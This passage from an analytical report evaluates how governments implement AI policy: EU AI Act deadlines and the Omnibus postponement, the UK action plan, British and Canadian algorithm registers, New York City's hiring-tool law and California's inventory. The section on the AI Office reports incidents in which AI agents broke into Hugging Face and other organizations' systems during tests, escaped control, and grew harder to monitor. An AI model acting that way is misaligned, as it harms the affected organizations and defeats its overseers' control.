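Governments' own statements can also obscure the difference between naming authorities and being ready to enforce the Act. In September 2025 Ireland announced that it was among the few states fully ready to enforce the Act, having named about 15 authorities, according to Euronews (2025). But its National AI Office, which is supposed to coordinate them, was not due to open until August 2026.

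When the Commission enforces other laws, it checks whether member states have empowered their authorities as well as named them. Under the Data Governance Act, a law on sharing data, it issued formal warnings to member states that had named authorities without fully empowering them, according to its announcement. It has also acted quickly under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. States had to name coordinators for that law by February 17, 2024, and the Commission opened proceedings against six states 67 days later (Lacourt, 2024, *European Commission sends letter of formal notice to six member states*). Three of the six had not named a coordinator.

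The Commission can bring the same kind of proceedings over the AI Act. In September 2025, 52 days after the deadline for national authorities, 31 civil society groups urged it to use the measures at its disposal. In their letter, EDRi's *The European Commission and Member States must keep AI Act national implementation* (2025), they accused the Commission of cheering on states that missed their deadlines.

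### How missing documents became a reason for delay

Companies' duties for most high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date was a year later. The case for postponing them was that the guidelines for deciding whether a system is high-risk and the standards for complying were both late. In many countries, companies also had no regulator to ask. Because authorities can penalize a company for classifying its system wrongly, companies risked fines for misreading rules that had not been fully explained.

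Andreas Holbak Espersen of the Confederation of Danish Industry made a related complaint to B.T. about the labeling rules. He said companies can't put off compliance until the next parliamentary year, so they should be able to expect authorities to be ready to advise them.

The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology laws. Under its proposal, the high-risk duties would have begun some months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other guidance were available, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028. Slow work by the Commission or the standards bodies would therefore have delayed the duties, up to those final dates. The law that passed sets fixed dates instead, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties start on December 2, 2027, for stand-alone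 systems, a delay of 16 months, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products, a delay of 12 months.

The standards were already overdue when the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules. The guidelines weren't due until more than two months later, so their lateness can't have prompted the proposal, though it made the proposal harder to oppose. The expected delay may also have slowed work on the documents, because it gave officials less reason to hurry. The idea of a delay was circulating even before the proposal. According to the 31 groups' letter, published by epicenter.works, member states were about to give their opinions on a "Stop the Clock" mechanism in September 2025.

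Besides the missing documents, fears about Europe's competitiveness slowed the Act, according to New York Times reporting summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

Critics answered that governments should do the overdue work and the Commission should make them do it. The 31 groups warned that every further delay would put people's rights and the credibility of the rules at risk. If a faulty system rejects someone's job application in early 2027, that person won't have the protections due under the original timetable, even though they had no part in the delay.

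Both sides have a point, but about different times. The critics' remedy might have worked in the autumn of 2025, when the Commission could still have opened proceedings against late states and begun writing common specifications. By the summer of 2026, keeping the old date would not have produced the missing standards in time. The member states also had an interest in the outcome. The Council, which represents their governments, gave its final approval on June 29, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. Less than two weeks earlier, 18 of the 27 had still not designated both of their authorities. The Omnibus entered into force on July 27, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun.

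### Scoring a deadline that has moved

The Omnibus also gave governments more time for some of their own duties. Each member state has to set up at least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised program in which companies can test AI systems before selling them. The original deadline was August 2, 2026. It is now August 2, 2027, according to a timeline from the Future of Privacy Forum, or FPF (2026). A state that opens its sandbox on February 2, 2027 would be six months late by the original deadline but six months early by the new one.

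For guidance, the postponement changes how useful a late document is. Lead time measures how long companies have the document before their duties start:

lead time = start of companies' duties − date the document came out

The table shows the lead time for two documents, measured from their first public drafts. The second is a template for assessing how a high-risk system affects people's rights, which some organizations must do before using one. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission was collecting comments on the draft in November 2026.

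| Document | Draft released | Lead time, old start (August 2, 2026) | Lead time, new start (December 2, 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines on high-risk systems | May 19, 2026 | 75 days | 562 days |
| Template for rights assessments | November 2026 | None; more than 3 months too late | About a year |

On the original timetable, organizations would have had to start making the assessments months before they saw even a draft of the template. On the new one, they have about a year to study it. The Act originally set the deadline for the guidelines 181 days before the high-risk duties began. Keeping that interval before the new start date would move the deadline to early June 2027, so a final version published on December 31, 2026, would seem about five months early. Against the date in the Act, it would be almost 11 months late. One commentary, *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification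 of High-Risk AI Systems* (datalawgy, 2026), suggests that the postponement may "offset" the delay. That is reasonable from a company's point of view, because the company has lost no preparation time, but the postponement doesn't change how long the Commission took.

The new dates are the right ones for deciding whether anyone is breaking the law and for measuring how much time companies have to prepare. For example, a member state without a regulatory sandbox in December 2026 is not in breach.

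The old dates are better for judging state capacity, because they show what governments thought they could do and how far they fell short. They are also more useful for forecasting. Someone estimating whether the high-risk duties will really begin in December 2027 should know that the EU postponed the first start date less than a week before it arrived, and that most of the preparatory work was late. A tracker that overwrote the old dates would not show these delays.

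Judging governments by the original deadlines can be unfair when lawmakers change their minds about the policy itself. If the EU had decided that sandboxes were a bad idea and abolished the duty to set them up, it would make no sense to record 27 states as permanently late. In this case, the missing standards and guidance were part of the argument for moving the dates, so a tracker should record the delay. But it shouldn't count a further 16 months of lag against the Commission because companies' duties start later, since lawmakers chose that interval.

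The deadline for the national authorities passed almost a year before the Omnibus took effect, so a state that missed it was late on either calendar. The safest practice is to record both dates, who changed the date, and whether it had already passed by then.

### What the AI Office has done with its powers

Some of the Act started on schedule. The first eight prohibitions, including bans on social scoring and on certain kinds of manipulation, took effect in February 2025. The European Commission published guidelines on how to apply them, according to its *AI Act* page. The transparency rules followed on August 2, 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Starting a rule on time is a weaker sign of capacity than what officials do afterward, because the start depends mostly on the date written into the law.

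The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models the same day. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). These powers don't depend on a company's consent, whereas the American framework for early access to models does.

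The office used the mildest of them within weeks, sending developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, writes that officials had been very cooperative until August but now expected companies to have their documents ready. Developers of models that pose systemic risks, the Act's term for the most far-reaching dangers, got additional questions. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

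Its most important inquiry concerns the summer 2026 incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organizations during tests.

| Step | Position on December 6, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ask both companies for information | Done in October |
| Ask follow-up questions | Done in November |
| Open formal investigations | Not done; reportedly possible in December or January |
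| Impose fines or restrict the models | Not done |

The AI Office sent the October requests because it considered the companies' voluntarily published documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. In November the Office asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

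News coverage has overstated how far the inquiry has progressed. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, described the October requests as an investigation. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that a spokesperson said in December that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. A tracker should record an investigation only once the Commission opens proceedings.

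Critics want the office to move faster. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. In November, several advocacy groups, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, asked EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and the removal of models from the market. They also want the EU to check companies' claims itself, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare. The New York Times reported that the office's AI safety unit had only about 40 people.

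Four months is a short time to judge a regulator, and the office would probably lose in court if it fined a company before reading its answers. It took three weeks to send its first requests for information, which compares well with the Commission's record on documents. But such requests take little effort, and the office has not yet shown publicly that it can test a model or make a developer change how it works.

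The AI Office may also lack the legal power to act on these incidents. The Act exempts research, and both companies' models escaped during internal tests. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risks properly. Legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers such cases. If it doesn't, the AI Office could meet every deadline and still be unable to penalize a developer that loses control of a model before release.

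## The UK action plan and the British and Canadian algorithm registers

The UK has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. Its main directive on AI is a plan for economic growth, and the government has published a count of how much of the plan it has carried out. The UK and Canada also require public bodies to disclose certain algorithms they use. Outsiders can now count the disclosures in both countries, but to judge compliance they also need to know how many systems should have been disclosed.

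### The government's count of 38

The UK government commissioned the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* from Matt Clifford, an AI adviser. The plan came out on January 13, 2025, and makes 50 recommendations on subjects such as computing power, data, skills and public services. According to Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater*, ministers agreed to implement all 50.

On January 29, 2026, the UK government reported that it had met its commitments on 38 of the plan's 50 recommendations, or 76%. Its progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), does not define "met". The clearest wording is in the summary on the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) page, which says the government "has met its commitments" on those actions. This suggests that the government scored itself against what it had promised to do about each recommendation,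 which may be less than the recommendation asked for. For example, if a plan recommended a national service and ministers promised to publish a design for it, they would meet their commitment by publishing the design, even if nobody ever built the service.

Industry bodies and law firms have commented on the count but not audited it. In *Delivery must now be the focus* (2026), the technology trade association techUK welcomed the progress but pointed out that many of the actions closest to real-world impact were unfinished, including expanding AI pilots nationwide and helping small businesses adopt AI. The remaining 12 actions, about a quarter of the total, may therefore take much more than a quarter of the work.

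Lewis Silkin's *AI report card update* (2026) gives the government "a solid C; perhaps even a B minus" and notes that the government had met only half of the recommendations on regulation. The government's public dashboard does show some failures. CMS's *UK AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) found that the dashboard lists one reform as not yet started, a change to the copyright rules on text and data mining (the automated analysis of large collections of works).

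The 76% is a claimed completion rate, so it is not comparable with the 7% that the Wilson Center could verify for the American action plan.

### Three recommendations, from claim to evidence

**Computing power.** The government committed to a twentyfold increase in public computing capacity for AI by 2030. In its progress report, it says it is "already making good" on this and cites Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that it launched in July 2025. The infographic for the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) shows capacity rising from 2 exaFLOPs (billion billion calculations per second) in 2024 to 21 in 2025, with a target of 420 for 2030.

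The starting point makes a large difference here:

20 × 2 = 40 exaFLOPs, but 20 × 21 = 420 exaFLOPs

The target of 420 is 20 times the capacity in 2025, after the launch of Isambard-AI. The new supercomputer therefore seems to be part of the baseline, in which case it can't also count as progress toward the twentyfold increase. If so, Britain had 5% of its target capacity in 2025, and capacity must grow by about 82% a year to reach the target on time. Isambard-AI also started up six months after the plan, so work on it must have begun before the plan came out.

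The government has set out how it plans to get the rest. In a roadmap presented to Parliament in July 2025, it promised up to £2 billion for research computing and a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh, according to Parallel Parliament (2025). In January 2026 it also promised to increase supercomputer capacity at Cambridge sixfold by that spring, which CMS says will cost £36 million. The simplest way to check progress on these promises is to measure how many exaFLOPs researchers can actually use each year.

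**AI Growth Zones** are areas where the government helps data center developers with planning permission and electricity. It had designated five by January 2026 and named them all, so anyone can confirm the number. It also credits the zones with £28.2 billion in investment and more than 15,000 jobs. But the same report says the zones still have to move "from designation to delivery", so much of the money and many of the jobs are presumably still promises. A count of operating data centers, with the power each one draws, would be much better evidence.

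The plan recommended that the government continue to support and expand the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. This recommendation has no end point, so "met" can only describe the situation on the day someone checks. The institute has grown, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced more money for it in October.

The government says the institute has used its resources to test 30 frontier models and had ten peer-reviewed papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2025. The number of models is the government's own claim, but anyone can read the papers. Ministers also use the institute's findings. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament in September that, according to the institute's tests, the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since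 late 2024. The minister also listed the institute among the organizations that had reported AI agents going beyond what their operators intended, and disclosing its own incidents makes the institute a more credible source on incidents elsewhere.

Of the three recommendations, this one has the best public evidence of continuing work. The evidence for the growth zones mostly shows that they were announced. For computing power, a machine exists, but how much it contributes to the target depends on the baseline.

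### A scorekeeper that no longer exists

In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the department that had published the count. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, responsibility for AI strategy, public-sector use of AI and the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, at the center of government. The Government Digital Service, which handles the rules on algorithmic transparency, moved to the culture department.

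Dunlop calls the change a mistake in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, an article from the Institute for Government, a research group. Dunlop argues that reorganizations are costly and that the department had only just got through its last one. The AI minister now has responsibilities in two departments, neither of which contains the Government Digital Service.

The case for the move is that officials close to the prime minister can put more pressure on other departments, as the White House seems to have done with Biden's 2023 order. Dunlop replies that the Government Digital Service struggled to drive digital reform when it was in the Cabinet Office. Either view could prove right, but the break-up makes the plan harder to follow for now. Each of the 12 unfinished actions needs a named new owner, and anyone updating the count of 38 should use the old department's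 test of "met" or publish results under both the old and new tests.

### Britain's records of algorithmic tools

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a common form on which public bodies explain how and why they use an algorithmic tool. In February 2024 the UK government announced that central departments would have to use the standard, according to its guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*. The Responsible Tech Adoption Unit's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2024) announced a new public repository for the records, which opened on March 7.

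*Public Sector*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Clark, 2025), sets out the scope of the standard. It is mandatory for all government departments, and for other public bodies that provide frontline services or deal directly with the public. It applies to tools that significantly influence public decisions or interact with the public. A program that picks out benefit claims for fraud checks would probably need a record, while a spam filter would not.

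| Date | Published records |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | 7 |
| May 2024 | 6, by subtraction |
| May 8, 2025 | 59 |
| July 14, 2025 | Over 70 |
| After the end of 2025 | 125 |

*Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (Data in government, 2025) reports 59 records, 53 of them added in the previous 12 months, which leaves six for May 2024. That is one fewer than in March, perhaps because someone withdrew a record or because the 12 months are approximate. Either way, the announcement that the standard would be compulsory had almost no effect for the first few months.

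The March figure is from Computer Weekly, which also reports a survey by the National Audit Office, the UK's counterpart to GAO. Eight of 32 organizations (25%) said they were "always or usually compliant" with the standard. Actual compliance may have been lower, since only seven records existed and at least one of the eight organizations therefore probably had none of its own. That organization may, however, have had no tool that needed a record, or may have filled in the form without publishing it.

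The early numbers were low partly because the standard had been voluntary. The guidance also lets public bodies withhold information that could endanger health and safety, harm law enforcement or someone's commercial interests, or help people game a process. These exemptions could explain why some records are missing, but not why others came out late. Broader weaknesses probably contributed. Computer Weekly reports that a session of the Commons Public Accounts Committee, which scrutinizes government spending, discussed obstacles to the AI plan, including data held in outdated systems and a lack of skills and leadership. The same problems would make it hard for a department to work out which algorithms it has.

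Publication sped up after the government set a narrower target with a deadline. It promised that by the end of 2025 departments would publish a record for every in-scope tool they had identified by March 2025. *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that they did.

That is a completion rate of 100%, but departments drew up the list of tools themselves. The rate excluded any tool that nobody had identified by March or that a department adopted after that. If a department had 20 tools that needed records, identified 12 and published records for all 12, it would meet the target while disclosing only 60% of those tools. The target also left out the public bodies associated with departments, although the standard is mandatory for many of them.

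The current rule also seems to let public bodies comply with only a plan to publish a record. The UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* requires them to publish a record "or show how you plan to publish" one. The rule would be easier to enforce if such plans had to include a date.

### Canada's assessments and its register

Canada adopted a stricter rule earlier, in its 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The directive requires federal departments to complete and publish an algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire about a system's risks, before they use an automated system to make or support decisions about people. A British record, by contrast, may describe a tool that has already been running for years.

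Publication of the assessments has been patchy. Researchers writing in The Conversation while Parliament was still considering an AI bill found only 18 published assessments (*The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*). Scassa writes in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that the assessments are meant to be on the government's open data portal, "and some are".

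The Canadian government also published its first register of AI systems on November 28, 2025, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). The register lists 409 systems in 42 institutions. The Secretariat met its deadline of the end of November, while few of the bodies in the American and European cases met theirs.

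What it had to deliver by then is less clear. The Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* describes a register with details of each system's data, training, quality checks, measures against bias, and privacy safeguards. But officials scored the commitment with an indicator that required only a "minimum viable product" built from existing information, and the government marked the work complete on that basis. A tracker that used the fuller description would need to check each entry for those details. It would probably rate the work as partly done, since the government calls the register an early version with only basic features and content.

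From January to March 2026, officials consulted the public about improvements, and they planned to publish what they heard in the fall, according to the Government of Canada.

### The missing denominator

Dividing the 18 assessments by the 409 systems, which gives 4%, does not show how much of its AI Canada has assessed. The two counts come from different dates, and departments have probably published more assessments since. The register also includes systems that are no longer in use. Most importantly, the directive covers only systems that help make decisions about people. A tool that translates documents or analyzes satellite images may belong in the register without needing an assessment.

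The true compliance rate depends on how many of the 409 systems fall under the directive.

| If the directive covers | Systems that need an assessment | Rate with 18 published |
|---|---|---|
| All 409 | 409 | 4% |
| A quarter | 102 | 18% |
| A tenth | 41 | 44% |
| A twentieth | 20 | 90% |

The same 18 assessments could therefore reflect widespread neglect or nearly full compliance. The British total of 125 records has the same problem, because nobody outside government knows how many tools need one. In both countries, the figure that would settle the matter is:

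disclosure rate = systems disclosed that had to be / all systems that had to be disclosed

A register supplies the numerator of this fraction, but the denominator has to come from other sources, such as contracts, job advertisements, press reports or freedom of information requests. Lawrence and colleagues checked the Homeland Security inventory against public sources in this way.

Contracts are a promising source for Britain. Computer Weekly notes that the government has hundreds of AI-related contracts, and a researcher could check a random sample of them. If 20 of 50 sampled contracts were for tools that need a record, and 12 of those 20 tools had one, the disclosure rate for tools that the government buys would be roughly 60%. This would be better than comparing the total number of contracts with the number of records, which would repeat the Canadian mistake. Some contracts pay for advice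 or for tools outside the standard, and one tool may involve several contracts. A sample of contracts would still miss tools that officials build themselves, such as Extract, which turns planning documents into data.

With two lists, a researcher can also estimate how many systems are on neither. Biologists use the method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations:

estimated total = (systems on list A × systems on list B) / systems on both

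If a register has 100 systems, an independent search finds 40, and 20 are on both lists, the estimated total is 100 × 40 / 20 = 200. The register includes half of the systems found by the independent search, so it probably includes about half of all systems.

The method works only if being on one list doesn't make a system more likely to be on the other. This is a serious problem in Canada because officials compiled the register partly from impact assessments, freedom of information requests and answers to parliamentary questions. A researcher who used the same sources for list B would find nearly every system already on the register and wrongly conclude that it was almost complete. New information requests, or contracts that officials did not use, would provide a fairer test. Even then, the estimated total would probably be too low, since large and controversial systems are more likely to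 appear on any list.

### What each design makes easier to check

The British standard is better for finding out about a particular tool. Each record follows the same form, so a reader can compare how two departments use similar software and ask about any answer that seems to lack detail. But each body decides for itself which tools need a record, much as American agencies do when they compile their inventories. If a body overlooks a tool, or wrongly decides that it has little influence on decisions, the repository doesn't show that a record is missing.

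Canada's register is better for seeing how widely the government uses AI. Central officials assembled it from several sources and then asked departments to verify the entries, so a department could not keep a system off the first draft just by saying nothing. Some of the sources, such as freedom of information requests, contain facts that departments had not volunteered. Outsiders can also check whether a single system complied with the directive by comparing the date of its assessment with the date it went into use. If the assessment came later or was never done, the department broke the rule.

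Scassa suggests linking each entry in Canada's register to its impact assessment where one exists. If each entry also stated whether the directive applies, with a reason, anyone could calculate the share of listed systems that comply. Britain could get most of this benefit by publishing the list of tools that departments had identified by March 2025, with the number they left out under each exemption.

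## Enforcement in New York City and self-reporting in California

Two American cases offer more direct tests than counting published records. In New York City, state auditors repeated a regulator's checks on employers and found far more potential problems than the regulator had. In California, journalists compared an official list of high-risk systems, which was empty, with systems they knew the state was using.

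### What New York City had to enforce

Local Law 144 of 2021 covers software that screens people for jobs and promotions in the city. Employers may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also post a summary of the results and notify candidates.

A bias audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and racial groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 30/40, or 0.75. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law, calls the audits "disparate impact" studies instead, because they measure only one type of bias.

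New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 2023. The city would have scored well on a tracker that counted documents, because the department had written rules, held public roundtables and published answers to common questions. The department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page lists the violations people can report.

The rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. For example, they cover a résumé score that counts for 40% of a hiring decision when two interviews count for 30% each, but not if the employer cuts the score's weight to 30% and raises each interview's to 35%. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that companies largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them.

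### Why so few people complained

The New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, published an audit in December 2025 of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller found the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The department relied mainly on complaints and received only two about hiring tools in that period, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026). Vilda Vera Mayuga, the commissioner at the time, had told the City Council that the department had not received a significant number of complaints (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

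The auditors called 311, the city's public information line, to test whether complaints would reach the department. Operators misrouted 75% of the calls, which never got there. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The test is better evidence than the number of complaints, because the auditors knew how many calls they had made and could count how many arrived.

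The number of complaints depends on more than the number of violations:

complaints received = violations × share that someone reports × share of reports that arrive

The department could receive only two complaints even if employers committed many violations. For example, if employers committed 80 violations, people tried to report 10% of them, and 25% of those reports reached the department, it would receive two complaints. The 80 and the 10% are invented, and people could also complain online, though the auditors found the instructions unclear.

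The share of violations that people report could be far below 10%. Candidates who never receive the required notice may not know that software scored them, so an employer that breaks the notice rule also makes a complaint less likely. Waiting for complaints works better for violations that workers can see for themselves, such as unpaid wages.

### Repeating the regulator's check

The auditors also tested the department's own reviews of employers. Auditors call this method re-performance, and it has three steps:

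1. **Take the regulator's sample.** The department had reviewed 32 companies with published bias audits, which it found through publications from Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU).
2. **Apply the same rule.** The auditors checked the same companies against Local Law 144, including the quality of each bias audit, the independence of whoever did it, and whether the company had posted the results properly.
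3. **Compare the results.** The department had found one problem. The auditors found at least 17 potential ones.

The department and the auditors reviewed the same companies, so the choice of companies can't explain the difference. If the department's one problem is among the auditors' 17, the department caught at most 6% of what the auditors found. Most likely, the department checked less thoroughly. It had a formal enforcement workbook but did not use it, and it did not consult the city's technology office about possible violations.

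However, the comparison does not prove that the auditors were right about all 17. They called the problems "potential", and some may depend on how the rule is interpreted. Others could have arisen between the two reviews, since a bias audit that was less than a year old when the department checked could have expired by the time the auditors checked. Investigating each problem would settle this, as would a review by a third party who had seen neither set of results.

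The comparison also does not show how many employers broke the law. One company may account for several of the 17 problems, so it would be wrong to say that 17 of 32 employers (53%) failed to comply.

The sample can't give a rate for the whole city either, because it included only companies that had published a bias audit and so left out any employer that ignored the law completely. Metaxa and co-authors (2025), one of them at the ACLU, describe extensive challenges in collecting the 116 published audits they knew of by early November 2024.

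If the auditors had also found only one problem, that would have suggested that the department had been careful, but not necessarily that employers were complying, because two reviewers who apply the same narrow definition will overlook the same problems.

### What has changed since the audit

The department told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, technical help from the city's technology office, and stronger reviews of bias audits.

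It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up ways of finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found, though it said it might look at some of them. Those steps would have best tested its claim that non-compliance was not widespread.

The department's point about resources is only part of the explanation. Mayuga testified that the department had received no new resources for the law and had no expertise in AI or discrimination, but it could have asked the technology office for help with its reviews, as it had when writing the rules.

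A new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, has since given the department more money and staff. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, came from the Federal Trade Commission with a reputation for aggressive enforcement. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to identify their automated hiring tools. According to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, Levine's AI strategy also emphasizes enforcing existing laws.

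A bill introduced in May 2026 would create an office in the department to take complaints about AI and recommend enforcement. That could stop complaints from getting lost, but it would do less for candidates who don't know software assessed them. A larger budget and a new office may not improve enforcement. Repeating the test calls and the review of employers would show whether they had.

### California's empty list

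California's Assembly Bill 302, signed in October 2023, requires the state's technology department to compile an inventory of high-risk automated decision systems that state agencies use, buy or develop. The department must report the results to the legislature every year.

The California Department of Technology published the first report, *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), in January 2025. Of the 204 agencies the department asked, 198 (97%) replied, and none reported a high-risk system.

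The news site CalMatters (2025) noted that California used algorithms to predict whether prisoners would commit more crimes, and had used predictive technology to deny unemployment benefits to 600,000 people. Neither use was on the list, even though the report's appendix shows that the prisons department and the Employment Development Department, which handles unemployment claims, both answered the survey.

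The law covers a system if it uses machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to produce a simple output, such as a score, that assists or replaces a discretionary human decision. The system is high-risk if that decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, including on housing, education, employment, credit, health care or criminal justice.

Officials could have read this definition in ways that left out their own systems without lying:

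- A prisons official might see a risk score as a fixed formula applied to a criminal record, and not as the kind of technology the law was about.
- An official handling unemployment claims might treat the six areas as a complete list. Benefits are not on it, though the word "including" suggests that the list is open.
- A university official might think software that flags cheating doesn't count because a person makes the final decision. This reading is harder to defend, because the law also covers systems that only assist.

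These explanations are possible, but the agencies did not give them. Each agency did decide for itself what to report, usually through its chief information officer, much as US federal agencies do for their inventories. An official who was unsure had little reason to say yes, because that meant describing the system in detail. If enough unsure officials said no, the statewide total could be zero even though nobody had hidden anything.

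### The second inventory

The second report, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), came out in June 2026, more than five months after it was due. It lists eight systems:

| Agency | Systems | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections and Rehabilitation | One that assesses prisoners' needs, one that predicts reoffending, and one that recommends responses to parole violations | In use |
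| California State University | One that monitors online exams and one that detects AI-written assignments | In use |
| Employment Development Department | One that flags possible unemployment fraud | In use |
| Cannabis Control | One that checks whether packaging might appeal to children | In development |
| California State University | A trial of screening job applications | Discontinued |

Some of these had been in use the year before, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026). Both reports quote the same definition of a high-risk system, so a change in the law's wording does not explain the increase. The technology department surveyed 182 agencies the second time, down from 204, mainly because it counted the state university once instead of campus by campus.

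Agencies seem to have applied the definition differently. The technology department interviewed agencies that reported systems and let others add one after the deadline. Press coverage of the first list may also have made officials more careful, though the report doesn't say why the answers changed.

The interviews probably did more to remove wrong entries than to find missing ones. Agencies reported 15 systems at some stage and withdrew seven. The withdrawals mostly look reasonable. One was a cybersecurity tool, two supported transport research, and another was a camera system with its automated features turned off. But the report describes no similar interviews with agencies that had answered "none".

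The second list is also incomplete because the law exempts the courts and the University of California. Stocktonia (2026) reports that courts in Los Angeles and Riverside counties are testing an AI tool that drafts orders. It also notes that the inventory omits the state university's contract for a version of ChatGPT, although a general assistant may not meet the definition.

CalMatters is compiling its own inventory of state and local systems. If that inventory draws on independent sources, researchers could use the two lists for a capture-recapture estimate.

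Whether or not the list is complete, its entries are useful because someone could use the details to question a policy or challenge a decision. For example, they show that prisoners with the highest score on the reoffending tool can't join certain programs that prepare people for release. To appeal an automated score, prisoners have to go to the county that reported their criminal history, because the prisons department can't change the score itself.

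New York City also relies on its own agencies to report their AI tools. A state audit criticized this approach (City & State, 2026). The city's technology office replied that its latest annual report had documented a record number of tools. As with the British and Canadian registers, the total number of tools in use is unknown, so this count doesn't show what share the agencies reported.

### How to interpret a zero

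A count at or near zero can have several causes, and each calls for different evidence.

| Possible cause | Example | What would help confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| There is little to find | Employers are following the law | A careful check of a random sample finds few or no violations |
| The definition is narrow | An employer gives a hiring score slightly less weight than an interview | The count rises under a broader definition, or agencies' written reasons for answering "none" depend on the wording |
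| Nobody is looking, or reports get lost | 311 operators send complaints to the wrong place | Test complaints disappear, known systems are missing, or a second reviewer finds more |
| People have stopped the activity | Employers no longer use the tools | Surveys or vendors' sales records show a fall in use |

Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some New York employers stopped using automated hiring tools even though the city was not enforcing the law. This would reduce the number of complaints but would not explain why test calls were misrouted, so more than one cause may apply.

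A zero from a random sample is much more informative than a zero from complaints. Suppose 5% of employers that use hiring tools are breaking the law, and inspectors check 60 of them at random. If the inspectors recognize every violation, the chance that they find none is:

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 5%

Finding no violations would therefore be good evidence that the true rate is below 5%. But if the inspectors recognize only half the violations, they would find none about 22% of the time even at a true rate of 5% (0.975⁶⁰), so finding none would be much weaker evidence. No one can do this kind of calculation from complaints without knowing how likely a violation is to produce one.

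Inspectors can estimate how much they miss by including cases whose answers they already know, as the auditors did with their test calls. California could have similarly checked its first inventory, which was empty, against state regulations. Those regulations require the prisons department to use the score that predicts reoffending, so the check would probably have revealed an omission.

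## What the gaps show about capacity to oversee advanced AI

New York's two complaints and California's empty list were both counts near zero, but probably for different reasons. Low scores in the larger cases are just as ambiguous. An agency may miss a requirement because it lacks people or money, its leaders don't care, the instruction is unclear, or the law prevents it from complying. It may also have done the work without making it public. Only some of these explanations bear on whether a government could supervise the developers of advanced AI.

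| Directive | Measure | Result | Most likely cause of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 and 2020 orders, AI in Government Act | Requirements verified as complete | 12 of 45 (27%) | Late guidance from OMB; unclear coverage |
| Biden's 2023 order | Requirements due within 180 days and verified | 49 of 69 (71%) | Unfinished or unpublished work |
| M-25-21, on agencies' own AI | Deployed high-impact uses with some safeguard information missing | More than 85% | Many entries predate the deadline; officials have other jobs |
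| 2022 intelligence provisions | Provisions the FBI had met | 3 of 15 (20%) | Inaction by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence |
| AI Action Plan | Recommendations verified as complete | 7 of 103 (7%) | Few deadlines; slow construction |
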